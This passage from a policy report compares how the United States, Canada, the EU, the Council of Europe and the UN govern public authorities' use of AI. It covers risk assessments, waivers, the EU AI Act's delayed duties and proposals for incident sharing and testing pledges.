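The portal has already changed an answer without explanation. On its first day it replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 presidential election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. A day later it declined to discuss past elections (NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*). The White House did not say whether anyone had altered the portal's settings. A public log of changes to the portal's instructions would answer such questions, and would help someone who had relied on an answer about benefits prove what the portal was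 telling people then.

Signing in also raises a privacy question. The order rules out a central system of records about the public, but it requires agencies to use one shared sign-in service, Login.gov. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) points out that the order does not specify what logs Login.gov may keep of the agencies a person visits.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

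Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The level of risk therefore does not depend on a single yes-or-no judgement. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, issued the directive. Because it also covers systems that only assist an official, it avoids most of the American argument about a "principal basis".

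Canada's directive also covers software that only follows fixed rules, so it would have required an assessment of Australia's Robodebt scheme. M-25-21 probably would not have applied to Robodebt, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

The assessment has roughly 100 questions. Some cover risk, such as how vulnerable the applicants are, how long the effects last and where the data come from. Others cover mitigation, such as consultation, data checks and routes of appeal. The risk answers are scored as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

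The table shows how one benefit system could move through the levels as its task becomes more serious. The examples are invented, and in practice the score would determine the level.

| Level and expected effect | What the system does | Who makes the final decision | Explanation of a refusal | Who must approve its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little, and brief | Grants a small one-off supplement to people already on a benefit | Software may | General information about common results | No special approval |
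| II: moderate, and short-term | Decides claims for a few weeks' support | Software may | On request | No special approval |
| III: high, and hard to reverse | Assesses whether people keep their main income | A person | With every refusal | The department's top official |
| IV: very high, and irreversible | Assesses whether severely disabled people keep the care they need to live at home | A person | With every refusal | The Treasury Board |

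At every level, the department must test for bias before launch, monitor the results, offer a way to challenge decisions and publish the completed assessment. From Level II upwards, it must also have outside experts review the system and tell applicants about the automation.

If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points by promising good safeguards, the tool takes 15 per cent off its risk score. Suppose the system that assesses people's main income scores 57 per cent, which is Level III. The discount lowers this to about 48 per cent, which is Level II. Software may then refuse claims without an official's involvement, and claimants get an explanation only if they ask for one. Good mitigation reduces risk, but here the discount would remove two of the protections that matter most to someone who loses an income.

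### Coverage and quality of Canada's assessments

The published assessments cover only a small part of the Canadian government's automation. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, released a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, compiled from news reports, parliamentary papers and requests for documents. The government had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. Many of the tools did not need one because they made no decisions about individuals, and systems that predated the directive were exempt unless the department changed them. But outsiders could not tell which tools were exempt and which a department had overlooked.

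In 2025 Canada launched a public registry of its AI systems, which should make such gaps easier to find. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) compares the registry to the American inventory but describes Canada's overall system as more rigorous, because the directive also requires a detailed explanation of risks.

The quality of an assessment depends on how a department describes its own system. The immigration department gave a Level II rating to a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. That rating is defensible because the tool can find straightforward applicants eligible and never refuses anyone, while officers decide the remaining cases. But applicants it does not fast-track may wait longer and face closer scrutiny, so a full assessment has to compare error rates for those who are fast-tracked and those who are not. Peer review should catch assessments that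 leave out such comparisons, and since 2023 departments have had to publish the review, or a summary of it, before the system launches.

### Who enforces the rules

Both rules are instructions from the executive to itself. In Canada, departments score their own systems, but Level III systems need approval from the department's top official and Level IV systems need approval from ministers. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on a department that breaks the directive. In the United States, OMB can demand answers from agencies, but agencies classify their own systems at every level of risk. Inspectors general provide a more independent check, as their audits of the IRS and the Small Business Administration show, but they usually audit a system after it is in use.

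Neither rule gives the people it affects much power to enforce it. Schneier on Security contrasts this with a 2016 French law, which entitles people to know when an algorithm was used in a decision about them and to appeal to a human reviewer.

Canadian courts have been cautious so far. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man challenged the refusal of his work permit, arguing that the decision relied on Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications in bulk. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. It held that the question was whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used. The immigration department did not consider Chinook an automated decision system, so it had published no assessment that the applicant's lawyers could use.

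### Paperwork or evidence?

Critics of such rules argue that officials learn to complete the forms without making the systems safer. Some evidence in the American inventories supports this. Homeland Security reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact in July but marked the appeals process "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being barred from travel or detained.

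Forms can also record safeguards that an agency no longer has the staff to provide. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Such an agency can still truthfully report that an official approves each case, even if the approvals are rushed. Peterson's warning that insiders learn to satisfy standardised checks also applies here.

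The main reply is that outsiders can use published forms to scrutinize agencies. Reporters noticed the deleted safeguards at Homeland Security only because they could compare two versions of the inventory. They also found that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. If the field for appeals is blank, a lawyer or a member of Congress can ask the agency why.

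That reply is right only if somebody follows up. Homeland Security had not answered FedScoop's questions when the article appeared, and it did not have to stop anything because of the deleted entries. The IRS audit was more effective because the inspectors could ask for the test records behind the forms and the agency had to respond. Publication therefore works best for directing auditors to the right systems. It would work better if agencies had to publish error rates and archive every earlier version.

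### When the promoter grants the exemptions

American chief AI officers, who can waive the safeguards, have much the same conflict of duties as Abu Dhabi's. ML Strategies (2025) lists their duties as promoting AI, reducing the risks of high-impact systems and advising on spending. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, called them "change agents and AI advocates".

Agencies have rarely needed waivers so far. FedScoop's survey found one in use, at the Department of Energy. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the department did not classify the tool as high-impact. By comparison, agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact after all, which suggests that classification matters far more than waivers.

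This is probably because a waiver is embarrassing. To grant one, an officer must admit that a risky system lacks a safeguard, then report this to OMB and the public. If the agency instead decides that the system is not high-impact, the missing safeguard is no longer a breach. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies are supposed to publish reasons for these decisions too. Customs and Border Protection published none for its identity tool. Many of the 110 decisions may be correct, but none of them needed independent approval.

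Canada has a milder form of the same conflict. The Treasury Board's staff both promote AI across the public service and maintain the directive. But they do not run the benefit or visa systems themselves, and a fixed scoring formula gives departments less room to choose the result they want.

OMB has a stricter model for exceptions. Under its August 2026 memorandum on Login.gov, an agency that will miss a deadline must explain why, with a personal certification from its head, and notify Congress (MeriTalk's *White House Requires Agencies to Use Login.gov for Public-Facing Websites*). Agencies don't need that certification to take an AI system, such as one that screens travellers, off the high-impact list. OMB could require both the certification and the notice to Congress for every removal. The notice would probably do more good, because agency heads also want to show progress on AI.

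## European law and international agreements

In the United States and Canada, the executive writes the testing rules for its own agencies and can relax them. The European Union's AI Act is a statute that applies to public authorities in all 27 member states. No minister can waive it, and no EU government can lawfully get ahead of another by skipping the checks it requires. In the rush-or-test model, two governments do better if both test, and the Act is the closest states have come to agreeing to do that. But most of its duties for public authorities are not due to begin until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them by 16 months in July 2026.

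### Banned and high-risk uses

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned a few uses of AI. An authority may not use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated matter. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile. They may use live facial recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

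High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. The Act's list includes AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential benefits, evaluates evidence for the police, examines asylum, visa or residence applications, or helps judges interpret facts and law. Because the list names tasks, an authority cannot avoid the duties by arguing, as American agencies can, that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. A supplier may still declare a listed system not high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory job, such as sorting documents by type, and does not profile people.

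The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where rivalry between states is strongest.

### One benefits system under the Act

Suppose a city buys software that estimates how likely each housing-benefit claim is to contain an error and recommends which claims to refuse. The software profiles claimants, so it is high-risk. The table shows how the main duties that will apply from December 2027 would work in this case.

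| Stage | Who acts | What the Act requires | What it could mean here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Supplier | Manage risks, check the data, test accuracy, write instructions, assess its own compliance and register the system | It measures errors for tenants with irregular pay |
| Before first use | City | Write a fundamental rights impact assessment, notify the regulator and register its use of the system | It identifies who could wrongly lose rent support and how they can complain |
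| During use | City | Assign trained people with authority to overrule the system, tell claimants about it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | A caseworker can pay a claim that the software recommended refusing |
| After a refusal | City | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The tenant learns that a mismatch in reported income raised the score |
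| After a serious failure | City and supplier | Report it and, if the risk continues, suspend use | The city goes back to deciding claims by hand |

The impact assessment is the duty aimed most directly at governments. A city must describe how it will use an AI system, for how long and how often, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. But the regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the launch, and the public database will contain only a summary. For police, migration and border systems, the entries are in a non-public section. An asylum seeker's lawyer may therefore have less information about the system used in a case than a housing tenant's lawyer would.

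For benefits systems, the supplier also certifies its own product. If the city builds the software itself, it takes on the supplier's duties as well as its own. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short too. Robodebt reviews went back several years. If a tenant received a similar demand after a year, the city might already have deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the records longer.

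A company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banned uses the limits are €35 million and 7 per cent. Each member state decides how much, if at all, to fine its own public authorities, so a city in one state could be fined for a breach that would bring no fine in another. Since taxpayers would bear the fine, a regulator's power to make the city stop using the software is probably the more useful threat.

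These duties would have given outsiders a better chance of discovering that the Dutch tax authority's risk model used nationality, but they would not have changed the law that made parents repay everything. The Act also leaves open practical questions about agents. Prabhakar and colleagues note that existing AI policies often do not directly address what an agent may do and when a person must step in. A city that let an agent collect evidence, decide the claim and write to the tenant would have to work out for itself where a caseworker could still intervene in time.

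### How the EU postponed the duties

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the delay in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the member states agreed in June 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. National Law Review (2026) warns against treating the delay as a general pause, and much of the Act already applies.

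| Rules | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | In force, but authorities need only support it and do not have to guarantee any particular level |
| National regulators' enforcement powers | In force since 2 August 2026, where the state has set up a regulator |
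| High-risk uses in benefits, policing, migration and justice | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities already in use before the duties start | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The duty to register and the right to an explanation will probably have little effect before December 2027. The EU did not postpone the parts of the Act that contain them, but it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, on which both depend. In the meantime, authorities still have to obey anti-discrimination law and data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects.

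The treatment of older systems gives a city a reason to hurry if its system is almost ready. If the city launches its housing software on 1 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has 32 months to comply, but if it launches two days later, it must comply on the first day. The original Act already included this grace period for public authorities, but the postponement extends it to systems launched during another 16 months.

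### Late standards or competitiveness?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, attributes it in its preamble to late technical standards and the slow creation of national regulators. Standards matter because the Act requires, for example, "appropriate" accuracy without specifying a number. Suppliers can presume they comply if they follow an official standard, but have to guess if there is none. The European standards bodies had been due to finish their work in 2025. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were due in February 2026 and still a draft that summer, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

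This is a good reason to give suppliers more time, but a weaker reason to give it to public authorities. A benefits office can list the people it could harm, train its reviewers and set up a complaints desk without a technical standard. The EU could have postponed the suppliers' duties and kept the impact assessments on schedule. The EU's AI Office still has to provide a template for those assessments, and they would have been less detailed because they rely partly on suppliers' test results, but tenants would still have learned more from them in 2026 than from no assessment.

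Some argue that strict rules hold European companies back while American and Chinese ones pull ahead. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the rules. That September Mario Draghi, the former central banker whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped much of the EU's economic policy, called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI. The European Union also cites competitiveness in the preamble, but to justify help for companies that must follow both the AI Act and product-safety law, not to justify delaying the duties of benefits offices or police forces.

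The two motives would lead to slightly different laws. If late standards were the only problem, the duties could start as soon as the standards were ready. The Commission's proposal worked roughly like this, with a final deadline in case the standards were never finished. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Suppliers therefore keep their extra time even if the standards arrive early, but late standards can no longer delay the duties automatically. Companies also wanted a date they could plan for, so the choice is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

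Opponents thought the EU was giving up protection it had only just won. A coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the wider package, which also changed data protection rules, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the case for simpler rules but worried about postponing core duties while AI was changing so quickly. They also objected to the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that suppliers had exempted from the high-risk list. The final law largely met this objection by keeping the registration requirement and only shortening the entries.

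Rivalry probably did help to weaken safeguards here, but it was mostly between companies and economies, which is not what the case against the adoption race predicts. It is hard to find evidence that ministers delayed the duties so that their own departments could adopt AI sooner, even though the Commission was urging public bodies to use more of it. Late standards made some delay difficult to avoid, and concern about competitiveness probably made it broader than necessary. Benefits claimants lost 16 months of protection largely as a side effect. This was still some way from a race to the bottom, because legislators repealed none of the main high-risk duties and added two bans.

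### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Governments that join must keep records on systems that could significantly affect human rights, give people enough information to challenge a decision, and provide a way to complain. They must also assess risks and, "where appropriate", test systems before first use and after major changes. That qualifier gives a government in a hurry wide discretion over testing.

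Members do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could describe an AI system that screens asylum seekers as a security measure, and the convention has no court of its own to decide whether that description is honest.

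Each member would have to report to a conference of all the members within two years of joining, and regularly after that. It would also need an independent body at home to oversee compliance. The conference could discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it could not fine a government or inspect a benefits office. People in the Council of Europe's member states can still take a human rights complaint to the European Court of Human Rights under a much older treaty, but people in Canada or Japan could not.

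The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more signatories had ratified at the start of December, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Two months after ratifying, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

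Many of the states keenest to adopt AI remain outside the convention. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, China, Singapore and Australia have not signed, while the United States and Canada have signed but not ratified. Some of these countries cannot join yet, because states that took no part in the negotiations must wait until the convention is in force and then be invited. Albania, which has an AI "minister", signed in June 2026, and Council of Europe (2026) counted it as the 21st signatory.

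### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations includes all of these states but requires less of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include experts from the United Arab Emirates, China, Singapore, Australia and the United States. They may assess evidence but not recommend policies.

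The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also finds that the practical effect of rules meant to protect human rights is seldom measured, and that there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

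Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Human oversight was an official theme, and civil society groups asked for impact assessments and for bans on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance. The co-chairs found "emerging convergence" in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise and its wider effects, unequal access to it, human rights, and the need for cooperation. None commits a government to test its own systems, and the dialogue could hardly have produced such a commitment because the General Assembly designed it as a forum without negotiations. The next one is in New York in May 2027.

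The United States has made a binding agreement through the UN even less likely. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology chief, told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects" any global scheme to control "superintelligence", the administration's new name for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator". He said that such a future would depend partly on sovereign nations that adopt the technology. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation at the same meeting.

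Kratsios had taken the same position in New Delhi in February, so this was settled policy. Rivalry with China is part of the reason. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that the US government's AI plan includes countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China wants the UN to be the main forum.

Kratsios also argued that each country's own representatives should regulate AI for their own people. This argument is reasonable for public services, because a parliament can require a test without anyone else's permission. It is much less convincing for military AI, where one side's untested system endangers the other. Kratsios accepted international dialogue but objected to new structures that could constrain AI. Governments could still share information or make pledges without such structures.

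### Sharing incidents and buying together

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) contains the most detailed UN proposal on government AI. It proposes minimum standards for how governments buy AI, disclose its use, allow audits and keep people in control, which would also apply to private contractors. It also suggests templates that would let countries recognise one another's documentation. The standards would be voluntary at first, because there are no negotiations and the United States is hostile. A smaller group of willing governments could start sooner.

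Sharing incident reports would probably be the easiest first step, because each government gains even if its rivals do too. Suppose a fault in a widely used model affects one permit application in 10,000. A small country that handles 5,000 applications a year would see the fault about once every two years and probably dismiss it as a fluke. Ten such countries would together see about five cases a year, enough for someone to notice a pattern. A useful report would name the model and its version, what went wrong, how many people it affected and how the agency fixed it.

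Other members could not easily prove that a government had reported everything, but they could compare its reports with court rulings, audits, news stories and notices from suppliers. Suppliers' notices matter because an agency may not know about its own failure, as in the Australian portal breach. To encourage honesty, members could keep security details confidential for a time and agree not to rank countries by the number of reports. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, so the EU could contribute its data once those duties start.

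Governments could also put the same terms in their contracts, requiring every supplier to hand over its test results, give notice before it changes a model, keep usable logs and allow audits. Compliance would be fairly easy to check if governments published these clauses, though an auditor would still have to confirm that a ministry had asked for the test results and read them.

Small states have the most to gain from shared terms, because a supplier can ignore demands from one small customer but not from twenty. Suppliers would benefit too if one set of documents satisfied all twenty. However, a government could drop the terms to get a new product first. Members could reduce that temptation by making exceptions public and giving every member the same early access. Terms about information would be easier to agree on than limits on use, which the Pentagon has refused to accept from its suppliers.

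### Peer review and pledges to test

In a peer review, officials from other countries would examine a government's AI systems and publish what they found. Governments already accept such reviews in other fields. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sends experts to judge how well each country fights money laundering, and it can put countries that do badly on a list that banks and investors watch. For AI, the reviewers could pick two or three systems that affect people's rights, re-examine a random sample of refusals and watch staff shut a system down.

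Members could draw the reviewers by lot so that friendly governments did not simply praise each other. A government with good safeguards would join because it now has no convincing way to prove that they work. A government with poor safeguards has little reason to volunteer, but rankings could give points for a published review, and lenders or foreign investors could ask for the results. Review teams would need access to personal files, which some governments would refuse to give foreigners. Those governments could instead let a domestic auditor draw the sample while the foreign team watched.

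A mutual pledge to test is closest to the remedy implied by the rush-or-test model, but it is also the hardest to enforce. A narrow pledge would work better than a promise to use AI responsibly, which would be useless because nobody could say when a government had broken it. For example, the six Gulf states could agree that before any of them lets an AI agent refuse residence permits, that government must test the agent on 1,000 past cases and publish the error rate at least 30 days before launch.

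To check this, the other members could give the agent 300 cases that its developers had never seen, adapted to the country's own permit rules. If the government claimed an error rate of 2 per cent, they would expect about six mistakes, and eighteen would be very hard to explain by chance. A state would join because it could test without falling behind a neighbour. The pledge could take effect only once all six had signed, so that nobody had to go first. The Emirates, which expect to lead, would have the least to gain, but they might still accept if a verified test let them advertise the region's most trustworthy service as well as its first.

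Military pledges are more valuable and much harder to verify. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country gained a way to inspect the other's systems. Neither would let a rival test its targeting tools, because the test would reveal how to fool them. The two countries could more safely exchange descriptions of their testing procedures, warn each other about exercises that involve autonomous weapons, and keep a hotline for accidents. These measures would not prove that a system was safe, but the hotline would let a commander who saw a strange movement across the border call the other side before responding.
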